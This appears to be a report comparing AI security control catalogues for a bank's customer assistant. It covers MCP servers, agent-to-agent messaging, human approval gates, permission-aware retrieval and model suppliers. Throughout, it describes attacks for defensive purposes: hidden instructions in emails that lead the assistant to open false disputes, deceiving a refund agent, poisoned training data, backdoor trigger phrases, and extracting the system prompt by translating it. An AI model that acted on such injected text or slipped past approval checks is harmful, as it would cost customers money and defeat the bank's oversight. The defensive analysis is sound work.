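FINOS, Databricks, AISVS and CoSAI name the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. AIS-11 is general enough to apply to MCP but does not name it. These controls would matter if the bank replaced its direct link to the payments system with an MCP server, or connected the assistant to an outside server for exchange rates.

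Databricks describes MCP as a standard for connections, not for governance. In its account, companies that adopt the protocol still have to add permission boundaries, pass on the user's identity and keep an audit trail. It divides its three controls by who runs the server:

- **DASF 68:** use servers that Databricks hosts and manages.
- **DASF 69:** host the organisation's own server, or a third party's, as an application on the platform.
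- **DASF 70:** connect to a server outside the platform through a managed proxy that handles authentication.

DASF 70 would help the bank connect to the exchange-rate server without storing a password in the assistant. But authentication only establishes which server the assistant has reached. An attacker who had compromised the genuine server could still make it return false rates or hidden instructions.

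MI-20 deals with that risk more directly. Its first tier requires a central list of approved servers, a proxy that blocks all others, and a security review of each server, repeated at least once a year. The third tier adds stronger checks on the data, such as digital signatures and comparison with other sources. DASF 70 and MI-20 therefore intersect. Both can use a proxy, but DASF 70 focuses on the connection, while MI-20 also covers the decision to trust the server.

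FINOS warns against assuming that MI-20's controls apply to MCP servers running on the same computer as the agent, because a local server may have no encryption or authentication and may run with all the user's privileges. CoSAI explicitly includes servers exposed on the local machine in its transport control and says they should not be trusted automatically. A company whose programmers use coding agents should check this difference, since a mapping that linked the two entries only as "MCP security" would hide it.

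CoSAI treats the security of a connection separately from whether the server is still approved. If the bank removes the exchange-rate server from its approved list on Monday, the server's certificate may remain valid until the end of the year, so encryption and mutual authentication would still work. Under CoSAI's Component Identity Provenance, the assistant would also have to check the register when it called the server, and would find that the server was no longer approved. MI-20's central proxy could achieve the same result if the bank updated its list promptly.

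### Which entries cover agents that talk to each other?

Suppose the bank adds a second agent that reviews disputes and can issue refunds. The hidden text might now cause the assistant to pass a false claim to the refund agent. Two more OWASP risks can apply here: Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) if someone forges or alters the message, and Cascading Failures (ASI08) if the assistant's mistake spreads.

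The most specific single mitigation is FINOS's MI-22. It calls for separate memory, credentials and running environments for each type of agent, and for a table of which agents may communicate. It also calls for encrypted messages, limits on the kinds of data that agents may exchange, and "circuit breakers" that cut off a failing agent.

Databricks lists three relevant risks: false information passed between agents (13.12), rogue agents (13.13), and people who exploit the trust between agents (13.14). The eight controls for 13.12 are all general ones, such as encryption, isolation, audit logs and limited access. They overlap with MI-22, but none is a table of permitted communication, so a company could meet all eight and still let every agent contact every other agent.

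Authentication would not stop the false claim in this example, because the message does come from the bank's assistant. The refund agent has to check whether the request is within the assistant's authority and whether other evidence supports it.

Under CoSAI's Agent Permissions, an agent acting for another should be able to do only what both agents are allowed to do. If the assistant may open disputes but not issue refunds, the refund agent may not issue a refund at the assistant's request. MI-22 also includes measures against gaining privileges through another agent, but CoSAI's rule is easier to turn into a test.

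Under this rule, the refund agent could never act on a request from the account holder and the assistant alone, because neither has authority to issue refunds. The bank would need a separate source of authority, such as an employee's approval, which is probably the right design for large refunds. For small ones, the bank could give the assistant permission to request refunds up to a fixed amount, which would limit what a deceived assistant could obtain through each request.

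### Where must a person approve?

CoSAI's approval requirement covers the most actions. Its Agent User Control calls for the user's approval whenever an agent changes the user's data or acts for the user. AISVS requires human approval for high-impact actions. FINOS lets the institution choose which actions need approval, and HITRUST 3039.0 requires only that people be able to intervene.

Databricks is harder to classify. Its white paper cites DASF 66 as a way to require human verification before an agent uses a tool in a high-stakes case, but the control's description covers collecting and analysing user feedback. In MI-24, FINOS distinguishes feedback from approval because feedback does not authorise a particular action. Evidence that the bank collects feedback would not show that anybody can stop a dispute, even though DASF 66 looks like a close match by title.

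The first tier of MI-20 includes human approval, but the second tier replaces it with closer monitoring. FINOS recommends the second tier for live systems of moderate risk and for customer-facing applications with oversight, which describes the bank's assistant. The third tier includes "All Tier 1 and 2 controls", so it is unclear whether the third tier requires approval again. MI-24 still applies to any action the bank has designated, so the bank should not treat the second tier of MI-20 as permission to remove approval from large disputes.

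#### Who approves, and what do they see?

FINOS names three approval patterns. In user confirmation, the person who made the request confirms it. In maker-checker, a second person decides. In dual authorisation, two independent approvers are needed. Under all three, an agent may not approve its own action.

User confirmation would probably work against the forwarded invoice, because the account holder asked about a fee and would be surprised by a message proposing 30 disputes. It would not work if the account holder had written the hidden text to obtain money dishonestly. CoSAI's user approval and MI-24 therefore only intersect, since CoSAI covers more actions but MI-24 can require someone other than the user to approve them.

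Under MI-24, the approver must see the final action, with the real account and amount, not just the agent's summary of its plan. The system ties the approval to a digital fingerprint of those details. If the amount changes from £50 to £500 after approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the bank has to ask again. The screen may also show the agent's explanation, but labelled as untrusted, because the hidden text could have influenced that too.

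The gate has to fail closed, so no dispute goes ahead if the approval system is down or nobody answers before the deadline. It also has to enforce spending limits when requests arrive together. Suppose the assistant may open disputes worth up to £1,000 in total a day without approval, and two requests for £600 arrive at the same moment. If the software checks both before recording either, both pass and the total reaches £1,200. FINOS therefore calls for the software to reserve the amount as part of the check.

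A crash can cause a similar problem. The payments system may open a dispute just before the assistant's software fails, leaving no record that the request succeeded. An automatic retry could then open a second dispute. MI-24 requires either that the payments system can recognise the repeated request or that a person investigates when the outcome is unknown. The other catalogues' approval entries are much less detailed, so a bank that meets them may still have this fault.

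#### When people stop reading

FINOS treats an approval rate that stays near 100% as a reason to investigate whether reviewers are approving requests automatically. The rate could also be that high because nearly all the requests are sound. The bank could check by adding a few test requests that reviewers should reject and counting how many they reject.

Many tools let a user choose "always allow" to avoid repeated approval requests. MI-24 allows advance approval if somebody with enough authority grants it for a limited set of actions and a limited time. "Open disputes under £20 during this session" could qualify. "Allow all tools" would not, because it removes the approval step instead of setting a rule for it. FINOS also requires a record of which actions ran under advance approval, so that an auditor can tell them apart from actions a person reviewed individually.

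### How well do filters and permission limits work?

Guidance and expert opinion from 2025 and 2026 support using filters to reduce the number of successful attacks, but not relying on them to stop a determined attacker. OWASP therefore advises developers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will fail and to limit the damage outside the model.

FINOS's remarks about weak filters are guidance and include no success rates. The incident records behind OWASP's 2026 list also do not settle how filters compare with permission limits. To compare the two defences fairly, researchers would need to attack the same application with only the filter, with only the permission limits, and with both.

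FINOS reports one measurement of a related filter, Cisco's scanner for malicious instructions and code in "skills", the add-on packages that extend an agent. After Cisco adjusted its rules, the scanner produced 77% fewer findings on its benchmark and still detected every malicious test skill. This shows that tuning can remove many false alarms without losing known attacks, but not how the scanner would perform against an attacker who studied the new rules. Screening a package before installation is also easier than screening every email.

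False alarms matter because malicious emails are usually rare. If the bank receives 10,000 emails a day and 10 contain an attack, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of genuine emails would stop 9 or 10 attacks and about 100 genuine emails a day. More than 90% of the blocked emails would be harmless, and an attack would still get through every two days on average. A stricter filter would miss fewer attacks but block more genuine emails.

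The case for permission limits depends less on measurement because software outside the model enforces them. The payments software may contain a bug, or someone may set the limit wrongly, but testers can check for both with ordinary methods, without having to guess every sentence that might manipulate the model.

Databricks makes a similar argument using what security researchers call the "lethal trifecta". An agent is especially dangerous when it can access private information, read untrusted input and take actions. Databricks argues that removing any one of these abilities reduces the risk. The bank's assistant has to read emails and account records to do its job, so its ability to act is the easiest of the three to restrict.

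Even Databricks claims less for filters than for the other controls. It says access limits remove the first condition in its example, while human feedback and network segmentation remove the condition that lets the agent act without a check. For untrusted input, it says guardrails, registered prompts and monitoring reduce the damage and make it visible. This is a reasoned example, not a trial, and the reference to human feedback has the problem with DASF 66 described above. The distinction still makes sense, because the bank can remove a permission completely but cannot identify every malicious email.

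Permission limits do not prevent an agent from misusing an action it is allowed to take, such as opening one false dispute for £90. They also do not stop it from giving an account holder the wrong deadline, because that harm needs no tool. Filters can partly cover both gaps. A bank with little time should therefore restrict the dispute function first, then add approval for large disputes, and use filters to reduce the attacks and bad replies that remain.

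## Which controls correspond for data, retrieval, models and suppliers?

Most of the controls the catalogues list for an AI system's data and models are familiar ones, such as encryption, restricted access and records of origin. The control most specific to generative AI is permission-aware retrieval, which gives the model only the passages that the user is allowed to read. When an outside company holds the training data, the bank has to rely on evidence from that company, and the catalogues set different requirements for that evidence.

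The table covers the data and the model behind the bank's assistant, in order from source to use. As with prompt injection, each entry's label shows how that entry relates to the mitigation in the same row from FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026).

| Asset and OWASP 2026 risks | FINOS version 3 | DASF 3.0 | AICM | AISVS 1.0 | HITRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning data (LLM02, LLM05) | MI-06, Data Quality & Classification/Sensitivity | DASF 10, Version data: intersecting | MDS-01, securing the training pipeline: supporting | Chapter 1, training data integrity and traceability: supporting | Controls over training data: supporting |
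| Model file (LLM04, LLM05) | MI-14, Encryption of AI Data at Rest | DASF 5, Control access to data and other objects: supporting | MDS-08 and MDS-09, checksums and signatures: supporting | Chapter 6, supply chain security for models: supporting | Checking where AI components came from: supporting |
| Document store and embeddings (LLM02, LLM09) | MI-16, Preserving Source Data Access Controls in AI Systems | DASF 64, Limit access from AI models and agents: intersecting | IAM-16, authorising access: supporting | Chapter 8, memory, embeddings and vector databases: supporting | Least privilege for generative models: supporting |
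| System prompt (LLM08) | MI-03, User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering | DASF 73, Register prompts: supporting | AIS-15, telling the system's prompts from other input: supporting | Chapter 7, output control: supporting | 12.09abAISecSystem.6, logging: supporting |
| Logs (LLM02) | MI-04, AI System Observability | DASF 37, Set up inference tables: subset | LOG-15 and LOG-16, logging inputs and outputs: intersecting | Chapter 12, monitoring and logging: supporting | 12.09abAISecSystem.6, logging: intersecting |
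| Outside model provider (LLM02, LLM04) | MI-07, Legal and Contractual Frameworks for AI Systems | DASF 38, deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities: supporting | A&A-02, Independent Assessments: supporting | Chapter 6, supply chain security for models: supporting | Inheriting a certified supplier's controls: supporting |

Of the 24 matches, 19 are only supporting, partly because a whole AISVS chapter is too broad to be labelled a closer match. The controls for logs match most closely. The table omits the FS AI RMF, whose objectives do not specify how to meet them.

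LLM04 and LLM08 had other meanings in OWASP's 2025 list. The vector entry, LLM08 in that list, is now LLM09. According to Invicti, its scope did not change, so a mapping to LLM08:2025 mainly needs the new number.

### Training data and the model file

If the bank fine-tunes a model on its records of past disputes, and a dishonest employee has relabelled some fraudulent claims as genuine, the model may learn to treat similar claims as genuine too. FINOS cites relabelling fraudulent transactions as an example of data poisoning, and warns that the effects can stay hidden until a major failure.

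Under MI-06, the bank would set measurable standards for its data, such as accuracy and completeness, and record where the data came from and how it changed. DASF 10 also covers the history of the data, and adds a way to restore an earlier version. Restoring the dispute records doesn't repair the model already trained on the bad examples, so the bank would also have to retrain it on the clean copy.

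Fine-tuning can also disclose information. FINOS warns that it embeds proprietary data in the model, where anyone with access to the model might extract it. A model has no access control over what it has learned, so the bank should keep restricted facts in documents instead.

MI-14 and the AICM's controls address different problems for the model file. MI-14's encryption stops a thief from reading a stolen copy, but it may not stop an insider with the key from replacing the file with an altered one. The AICM's checksum (MDS-08) or signature (MDS-09) can reveal the replacement. The bank would need both kinds of control for any model it stores itself, as well as a file format that cannot contain a hidden program (MDS-13).

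FINOS also warns of backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when it receives a particular trigger phrase. A signature cannot reveal a backdoor planted before the maker signed the file. FINOS counts processor firmware and machine learning libraries as part of the supply chain, and a signature on the weights covers neither.

### How does retrieval carry a document's permissions?

Suppose the bank's assistant also serves companies, and the bank has negotiated special fees with some of them. The document store contains the standard fee schedule, which anyone may read, and a fee agreement with a bakery chain, which only the chain and its account managers may read. An employee of a haulage company asks what discount a business can get on transfers. The bakery chain's agreement may well be the closest match in meaning. An ordinary search would then pass it to the model, which could quote it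 in the reply.

Permission-aware retrieval prevents this in four steps:

1. When the software team indexes a document, the software copies the document's permissions onto every passage.
2. When somebody asks a question, the application confirms who they are and looks up their current groups in the bank's identity system.
3. The search considers only passages that this person may read.
4. The application adds the closest of those passages to the model's input.

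Let A(p, t) be the set of people who may read passage p at time t. When user u asks a question at time t, the system should search only the passages p for which u ∈ A(p, t). The haulier's employee is not in the set for the bakery's agreement, so the model never receives the agreement and cannot reveal it, however the question is worded.

FINOS's *Preserving Source Data Access Controls in AI Systems* describes several ways to enforce the source data's permissions. The vector database can enforce them itself, if it supports permissions for individual passages. The bank can keep a separate store for each group of readers, which is simple for three groups but hard to manage for 500 corporate customers. Software in front of the store can restrict each query to permitted data or remove forbidden passages from the results before they reach the model. FINOS strongly discourages relying on the system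 prompt to enforce the permissions.

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* likewise recommends permission-aware vector stores, with strict partitions between groups of users. A partition alone would separate the bakery chain from the haulier, but it would not enforce any differences in permissions between people within the chain.

The order of searching and filtering affects the quality of the answers. Suppose the software finds the five closest passages and then removes those the user isn't allowed to read. If each passage has an independent 20% chance of being permitted, one remains on average, and about a third of the time none remain (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The software misses any permitted passages further down the list. Filtering before or during the search avoids this.

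Filtering afterwards can also reveal that a document exists, for example if the assistant says it has hidden four results. FINOS gives the example of someone probing a store for "Company A to acquire Company B". Even a hint that such a passage exists could disclose a secret deal. The assistant should give the same response whether the store holds a forbidden passage or nothing on the subject.

Filtering restricted information out of the finished reply is a weaker defence. A filter might detect the bakery's name or an exact fee, but miss a sentence saying that a large food retailer pays about half the standard rate. FINOS notes that when a model combines permitted and forbidden passages, it is hard to stop the model from revealing restricted information.

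#### Whose permissions count?

The search has to use the permissions of the person asking, or the assistant could disclose restricted documents, as the agent in Databricks' example disclosed executive pay. Besides DASF 64, Databricks lists DASF 57, which grants access based on attributes such as a person's role, and DASF 58, which filters and masks data.

The bank's assistant also answers emails, whose sender addresses are easy to forge. If it treated an address as proof of identity, a stranger could obtain the bakery's agreement by forging the bakery's address. The search should use only public documents until the bank has authenticated the sender.

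### What goes wrong when only indexing checks permissions?

In the simplest failure, the indexing software has permission to read every document but copies the text without each document's access permissions. Anyone who can use the assistant can then search all of it. An auditor who checked only the indexing account would find nothing wrong, because each read was authorized.

Less obviously, the software can copy the permissions correctly but fail to update them. Suppose the store records on Monday that an account manager may read the bakery's agreement. On Tuesday she moves to another department, and the document system stops letting her open the file. On Wednesday she asks the assistant about the bakery's fees, and it answers from the stored passage, which still lists her as a reader.

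Storing the names of groups instead of individuals solves part of the problem, because the application can look up each group's members when someone asks a question. It does not help if the document's owner changes which groups may read the document.

| Change after indexing | Names of individuals stored | Names of groups stored, membership checked live | Source permissions checked live |
|---|---|---|---|
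| An employee leaves a group | Old access continues | Access stops | Access stops |
| The owner removes a group from the document | Old access continues | Old access continues | Access stops |
| The owner deletes the document | Old access continues | Old access continues | Access stops, if the software treats a missing document as forbidden |

After a permission changes, the old access continues until the next index update. If the index updates every midnight, a change made at a random time takes effect after 12 hours on average and 24 at most. With weekly updates, the average is three and a half days. FINOS recognises that keeping the copied permissions up to date is a continuing challenge, but it sets no maximum delay, so the bank has to choose one.

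Checking the source system for every passage in a large store would be slow. A practical compromise is to narrow the search with the stored permissions, then check the source only for the few passages about to enter the model's input. If the assistant uses five passages and they all pass, it needs at most five live checks. A newly granted permission may take a while to take effect, but a withdrawn one stops working immediately.

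Live permission checks on the store don't cover copies of the data held elsewhere. The assistant's memory may contain the bakery's fees from an earlier conversation, and a cache may hold a finished answer. FINOS warns that sensitive data can leak from prompt logs and caches as well as from the vector store. When the bank withdraws a permission, it needs to delete these copies or recheck the user's permissions before the assistant uses a copy.

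#### How to test it

FINOS's catalogue for systems with several agents also has a testable version, control CCC.MARefArc.CN22 (*Preserving Source Data Access Controls in AI Systems*), which FINOS maps to MI-16. It requires that retrieval "enforce the access controls of the underlying source data" for whoever makes the request, and that filtering happen before the material reaches the model.

Neither requirement gives a time limit. An auditor could create a document containing an invented phrase, give a test user permission to read it, and confirm that the assistant can find it. The auditor would then withdraw the permission in the document system and ask again in the old conversation and in a new one. The auditor should check the model's input as well as its reply, because the model may receive a forbidden passage without mentioning it.

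Passing would not show that the original permissions were right. Bryant points out in *Foundational considerations in mitigating AI data risk* that an assistant may expose highly confidential data where an organisation has no classification labels or detailed access controls. If somebody once shared the bakery's agreement with all staff by mistake, permission-aware retrieval would still make it available to all of them. The assistant makes the mistake more serious because employees can find the file without knowing that it exists.

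FINOS also links CN22 to the threat of poisoned embeddings, but checking who may read a document does little to prevent harmful edits. An employee with permission to edit the dispute rules could change a deadline from 60 days to 6, and the assistant would give the wrong answer without receiving any hidden instruction. The bank needs restricted editing rights, a second person to approve changes, and a way to restore the old text, such as DASF 10. These controls would also help with honest mistakes, since OWASP notes that poisoning can be unintentional.

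It is safest to leave some documents out of the assistant's store. No account holder needs the bank's guide for fraud investigators, so the customer assistant's store need not contain it. MI-02, on filtering data from knowledge bases, likewise limits the data to what the business function needs. It also suggests masking names or replacing exact details with general ones before indexing. However, the assistant cannot answer questions about a company whose name has been masked.

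### System prompts and logs

None of the table's entries for the system prompt guarantees that it will stay secret. DASF 73 keeps versions of prompts and validates them, which helps the bank find out who changed an instruction but does not stop the model from repeating it. A filter under MI-03 could block a reply that quotes the prompt exactly, but an attacker might get the model to translate or summarise it instead. FINOS warns that a leaked prompt can also expose the filtering rules written into it.

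OWASP advises keeping secrets out of the prompt. An auditor can test whether the bank has followed this advice by searching the prompt for passwords, customer data and limits that no other software enforces. FINOS prefers that passwords and keys be kept in a dedicated system, which is ordinary security advice.

A full log of what the assistant received and wrote is also a second copy of the bank's confidential data. If the assistant correctly shows the bakery's fees to the bakery's staff, the log will contain those fees, and anyone who can search the log can read them without going through the retrieval check. LOG-08, LOG-10 and HITRUST's logging requirement address this risk.

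FINOS is less definite about what to record. MI-04 lists complete prompts among the data to consider logging, where permissible. For agents, FINOS recommends a common format in which recording prompt text is off by default. The bank could log passage identifiers, document versions and permission decisions for every question, and keep the full text only for cases it has reason to investigate. An auditor could still establish which documents the model received, provided the bank keeps the old versions.

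### Which of these controls are new?

Most of these controls are ordinary ones applied to new kinds of asset. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* maps the AICM to SP 800-53, which helps show how much an existing security programme already covers. The table uses that mapping where it fits the wording of the controls. The remaining matches are based on a comparison of the controls' subjects.

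| Safeguard | Ordinary control in SP 800-53 | What generative AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting embeddings, model files and logs (MI-14, CEK-03) | SC-28 | New kinds of file to encrypt |
| Limiting who and what can use the data (MI-12, DASF 5) | AC-3, AC-6 | Models and training pipelines need roles of their own |
| Detecting a changed model file (MDS-08) | SI-7 | Very little, because a checksum works on any file |
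| Assessing suppliers (MI-07, A&A-02) | SA-9, CA-2 | Questions about training data and the use of prompts |
| Carrying permissions into retrieval (MI-16, IAM-16) | AC-3, AC-16 | Separate passages, search by meaning and blended answers |
| Blocking prompts that extract training data (MI-01) | SI-4, loosely | The model can reveal data that it learned |

The mapping needs checking. It links MDS-09 to privacy controls and MDS-13 to risk management, but in version 1.1 of the AICM these two controls cover model signatures and file formats. Either the controls changed after version 1.0.3 or the links are wrong. Even a correct link doesn't mean that the old control is sufficient. AC-16, for example, covers attaching security attributes to information, but the bank still has to make sure that the attributes are kept when software splits a document into passages.

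Organisations can overlook new assets, such as vector databases, when they apply an ordinary control like encryption. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends encryption in its guidance on data for developing, testing and running AI systems. FINOS adds that default security settings differ considerably between vector databases, so a bank that encrypts all its conventional databases should still check its vector database. Some vector search tools work in memory, but FINOS warns that any index they save to disk also needs encryption.

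Embeddings, which are lists of numbers, need this protection because an attacker can often reconstruct the original text from them. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, a paper FINOS cites, demonstrated this. Encryption at rest protects the data on a stolen disk, but a running database decrypts the embeddings for any account that is allowed to query it. The bank therefore has to restrict direct access to the database as well as access through the assistant.

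The bank should also remove sensitive details before text is converted to embeddings, especially if an outside service does the conversion. A conventional tool can search a document for account numbers, but FINOS notes that data is hard to inspect or filter once it is in embedding form.

### What can the bank accept from a model provider?

The bank cannot check the model's training data for poisoning or confidential records, and the catalogues deal with this in different ways.

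| Set | How it divides the work | Evidence it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| FINOS | The bank sets terms in the contract and investigates the provider | Contract terms, security certifications, SOC 2 Type II reports, penetration test results, information about training data |
| AICM | The model provider, application provider and customer have separate duties | Independent assessments at least once a year, and evidence about model safety and data handling |
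| AISVS | The bank can ask the provider to meet individual requirements | The result of a test, inspection or audit |
| HITRUST | The bank inherits the part of a control that a certified supplier operates | An approved outside firm's assessment of the supplier |
| DASF | Categories separate Databricks' work from the customer's | Databricks' commitments for its own platform |
| FS AI RMF | The bank has to achieve the objectives that apply to it | Whatever shows that its chosen controls are good enough |

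Of the catalogues, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is the strictest about the evidence needed to meet a single requirement. A provider's general statement that it takes data quality seriously would not be enough. AISVS suggests that a bank cite specific requirements to a provider, but it does not oblige the provider to answer. A small bank may have to choose between a provider that offers little evidence and a less capable model with better documentation.

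The AICM gives the customer more steps to follow. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to obtain the provider's audit report or certification, look for gaps that matter to their use, and raise concerns. It also advises them to ask for evidence of AI-specific controls and track whether the provider fixes critical findings. The customer's audit policy should extend to the provider's own suppliers, such as a company that cleans or labels its training data.

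The bank also built the assistant, so it has an application provider's responsibilities as well as a customer's. Under the AICM, application providers and model providers each need independent assessments of the components they are responsible for. The bank would have its retrieval checks assessed, while the model provider's assessment should cover the training data. If both assessments exclude the platform that connects the two, neither party has evidence for that part.

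FINOS relies more on the contract. MI-07 covers whether and for how long the provider keeps prompts and replies, where it stores them, and whether it trains on them or shares them. It also covers what data trained the model, but the bank need only "seek information" about this as appropriate. FINOS also suggests asking for indemnity against copyright claims, which could compensate the bank for a lawsuit but would not make the training data safer.

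#### What the evidence can and cannot establish

A SOC 2 Type II report contains an auditor's findings on whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. It could show that only authorised staff had access to the stored training data, but not that a dataset was clean when the provider downloaded it. The bank should therefore match each document to a specific question and check that the report covers the service it uses.

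The bank can test the finished model, but testing is a poor way to find a well-hidden backdoor. Suppose the trigger is one ordered pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 2.5 billion possible pairs, so a million prompts, each trying a different pair, would cover only 0.04% of them. A clean result is useful evidence of how the model handles ordinary questions, but weak evidence that no backdoor exists. To judge whether one exists, the bank depends mainly on the provider's records of where the data came from and who could change it.

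Promises not to keep data are also hard to verify, because a customer cannot search all of a provider's servers. In MI-01, FINOS wants the bank to require minimal retention by contract and to check it technically. One partial check uses canary tokens, which are invented details that should appear nowhere else. The bank could include a fictional customer's name in some prompts and then watch for it in public sources. Using a different name for each supplier would help show which one leaked.

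If the name appears, the bank has strong evidence of a leak, but the provider may have kept the data even if the name never appears. FINOS also suggests looking for cryptographic fingerprints of sensitive text, which can identify an exact copy but not a model's paraphrase.

If the provider will not answer a question, the bank should record this as an open risk and name the person who accepted the risk. The bank can then rely less on the missing answer, for example by masking account numbers before they leave the bank, or by requiring an employee to approve disputes until the provider supplies better evidence.

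## Where do the catalogues disagree about what counts as security?

The catalogues differ most over bias and inconsistent output. FINOS lists both as risks, but neither is among HITRUST's 13 threats or OWASP's ten risks for LLM applications. All seven sets below cover false output, cost and availability in some way, although some count only attacks and others also include accidents.

| Set | False or invented output | Bias | Cost and availability | Inconsistent output |
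|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINOS version 3 | RI-04 | RI-16 | RI-07 | RI-06 |
| FS AI RMF | Valid and reliable | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Secure and resilient | Valid and reliable |
| DASF 3.0 | Risk 9.8 | Partly: DASF 54 can block hate speech | Risk 9.7 | Partly: automated evaluation |
| AICM 1.1 | Partly: output validation | Audit steps for A&A-04 | MDS-11 | Partly: MDS-10 |
| AISVS (draft numbers) | 7.2 and 7.8 | Dropped from the title of chapter 1 | 7.4.1 | Partly: 7.2.1 |
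| HITRUST | Confabulation; 12.09abAISecSystem.3 | Only where an attack causes it | Denial of AI service; rate limits | Not among the 13 threats |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 | LLM07 | As a cause of LLM07 | LLM06 | No entry |

"Partly" means that a control may help but has another main purpose. The FS AI RMF row lists the matching qualities of trustworthy AI from the NIST guide that the framework adapts. The AISVS numbers come from OWASP's *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, a chapter of a March 2026 draft, so it is worth checking them against version 1.0 before citing them.

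Even FINOS, the set with the fullest coverage, classes all four matters as operational risks and has a separate group for security. It includes them because it covers AI governance as a whole.

### False or invented output

In one of FINOS's examples under RI-04, a customer asks a banking chatbot for their last five transactions, and the chatbot invents a payment to a shop that doesn't exist, even though nobody has attacked the system. FINOS says that RAG makes such errors less likely, but that no reliable method can restrict a model to the facts it receives.

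FINOS cites WikiChat, an older research chatbot that draws on Wikipedia and reached 97.9% factual accuracy in conversations about recent topics. If each claim has a 97.9% chance of being right and a reply makes five independent claims, about 10% of replies will contain at least one error (1 − 0.979⁵).

OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, the predecessor of the current LLM07, recommends RAG, automatic validation of important output, human fact-checking, and clear warnings to users. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition also advises that the model verify claims before acting on them.

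The AISVS draft turns similar advice into requirements at three levels:

- **Level 1:** the system estimates how reliable each answer is. It also names the source documents, using the search software's own records instead of citations that the model writes.
- **Level 2:** the system blocks or replaces answers that score below a set threshold. It also flags confident factual claims that the model made without first using a relevant tool to check them.
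- **Level 3:** the system checks high-risk answers by independent means, such as fixed rules or a second model, and traces each sourced claim to a retrieved passage.

A reliability score alone is a weak safeguard, because a model can be confidently wrong. Naming the source is not enough either, because the bank's assistant might retrieve the right dispute rules, cite them correctly and still misstate the deadline. The level 3 check against the passage is the most likely to catch that mistake.

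HITRUST lists confabulation as a threat and describes inaccurate output as "an integrity issue". Its closest requirement is for human intervention (12.09abAISecSystem.3, also numbered 3039.0), which HITRUST links to OWASP's advice on human oversight of misinformation. HITRUST's output filtering requirement (07.10eAISecSystem.1) is about sensitive data such as personal phone numbers, so a filter could meet it and still let an invented fee through.

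Databricks lists hallucinations as risk 9.8, and its controls include RAG and automated evaluation. The AICM's output validation is broad enough to include accuracy checks but does not explicitly require them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* recommends automated fact-checking and tests against hallucination benchmarks, but this guidance is not part of the AICM's control text.

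### Cost and availability

The catalogues agree most closely on availability, partly because it has long been one of the three aims of information security, alongside confidentiality and integrity. The usual control is a limit on use. The AISVS draft requires strict limits on each user's requests and tokens, and HITRUST has a requirement on rate limits.

A limit on the number of requests does not cap spending, because some requests cost far more than others. Suppose the bank allows each user 100 requests an hour and pays £5 per million tokens. A hundred ordinary questions of 1,000 tokens each would cost it 50p. An attacker could send 100 requests of 100,000 tokens each and cost it £50 without exceeding the limit. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 entry therefore calls for spending caps, circuit breakers for agents, and controls that count tokens.

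The catalogues treat accidents differently. HITRUST defines denial of AI service as an attack that overwhelms the system, for example by asking the model to do a very slow task before it answers. FINOS also counts a badly written script that calls the model too often, a supplier's outage, and a memory leak in the software that runs the model. Rate limits help with the script but not the outage, for which a bank needs a fallback. The AICM has separate threat categories for denial of service and for failure of the model or service, and MDS-11 requires organisations to prepare for the latter.

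### Bias

FINOS's RI-16 covers unfair treatment in lending, insurance, marketing and customer service. A credit model may learn from past discrimination, or use a postcode as a stand-in for race. An assistant may also give worse help to customers who write in non-standard English. The hate speech filter in DASF 54 would not detect this, because the replies could still be polite.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, auditors check how a provider keeps up with changing laws, including those on bias and fairness, and whether it has safeguards such as bias mitigation. These checks are part of a control on legal and regulatory compliance, so the AICM covers bias here mainly as a legal duty.

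OWASP changed the title of AISVS's first chapter from "Training Data Governance & Bias Management" in an earlier draft to "Training Data Integrity & Traceability" in version 1.0. It also changed its description of the standard from a checklist for security and ethical considerations to a catalogue of testable security requirements. Some requirements may still help to reduce bias, since an organisation that knows where its data came from can check it for missing groups.

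Whether HITRUST covers bias depends on its cause. It places fairness under AI ethics, outside the certificate's scope, but mentions biased outcomes as a possible effect of poisoned datasets and models from suppliers. Its controls on poisoning would apply if an attacker altered the bank's lending data to disadvantage one group, but not if the data recorded decades of unfair decisions, even though the rejected applicants would suffer the same harm.

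### Inconsistent output for the same input

Only FINOS has a separate entry, RI-06, for the risk that a system gives different answers to the same question. Suppose a bank's assistant has an independent 95% chance of giving the right dispute deadline each time it is asked. If two customers ask, there is a 9.5% chance that one gets the right answer and the other a wrong one (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). The bank may find it hard to justify the difference to either customer.

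FINOS notes that lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, makes output more consistent. But an assistant asked about a deadline could then give everyone the same wrong date. For fixed facts like this, it is better for ordinary software to insert the date from an approved table.

Consistency and accuracy are separate properties, but a mapping can obscure the difference. FINOS's cloud catalogue links a single threat to RI-04, RI-06 and OWASP's Misinformation entry. Anyone following those links could conclude that controls on misinformation also deal with inconsistency. The catalogue's control CCC.GenAI.CN08 requires a formal programme of quality evaluation and adversarial testing before a system goes live. Such a programme could measure both accuracy and consistency, provided testers ask each question many times.

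HITRUST acknowledges that random output makes conventional software testing harder, but it treats repeatability as part of trustworthiness, separate from security. The AICM's MDS-10 covers sudden or unexpected changes in performance, so it would help if an assistant's error rate jumped from 5% to 15%, but not if the rate stayed at 5%.

There is still a security argument for measuring variation, because an attacker can repeat a refused request until the model complies.

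### Why the sets draw the line in different places

Financial firms have to answer for bad outcomes whatever the cause. FINOS connects biased decisions with fair lending laws, and outages with supervisors' expectations about business continuity. It also cites guidance on model risk, which covers models that are simply wrong. The FS AI RMF is broad for similar reasons, since the U.S. Department of the Treasury also wants it to help protect consumers.

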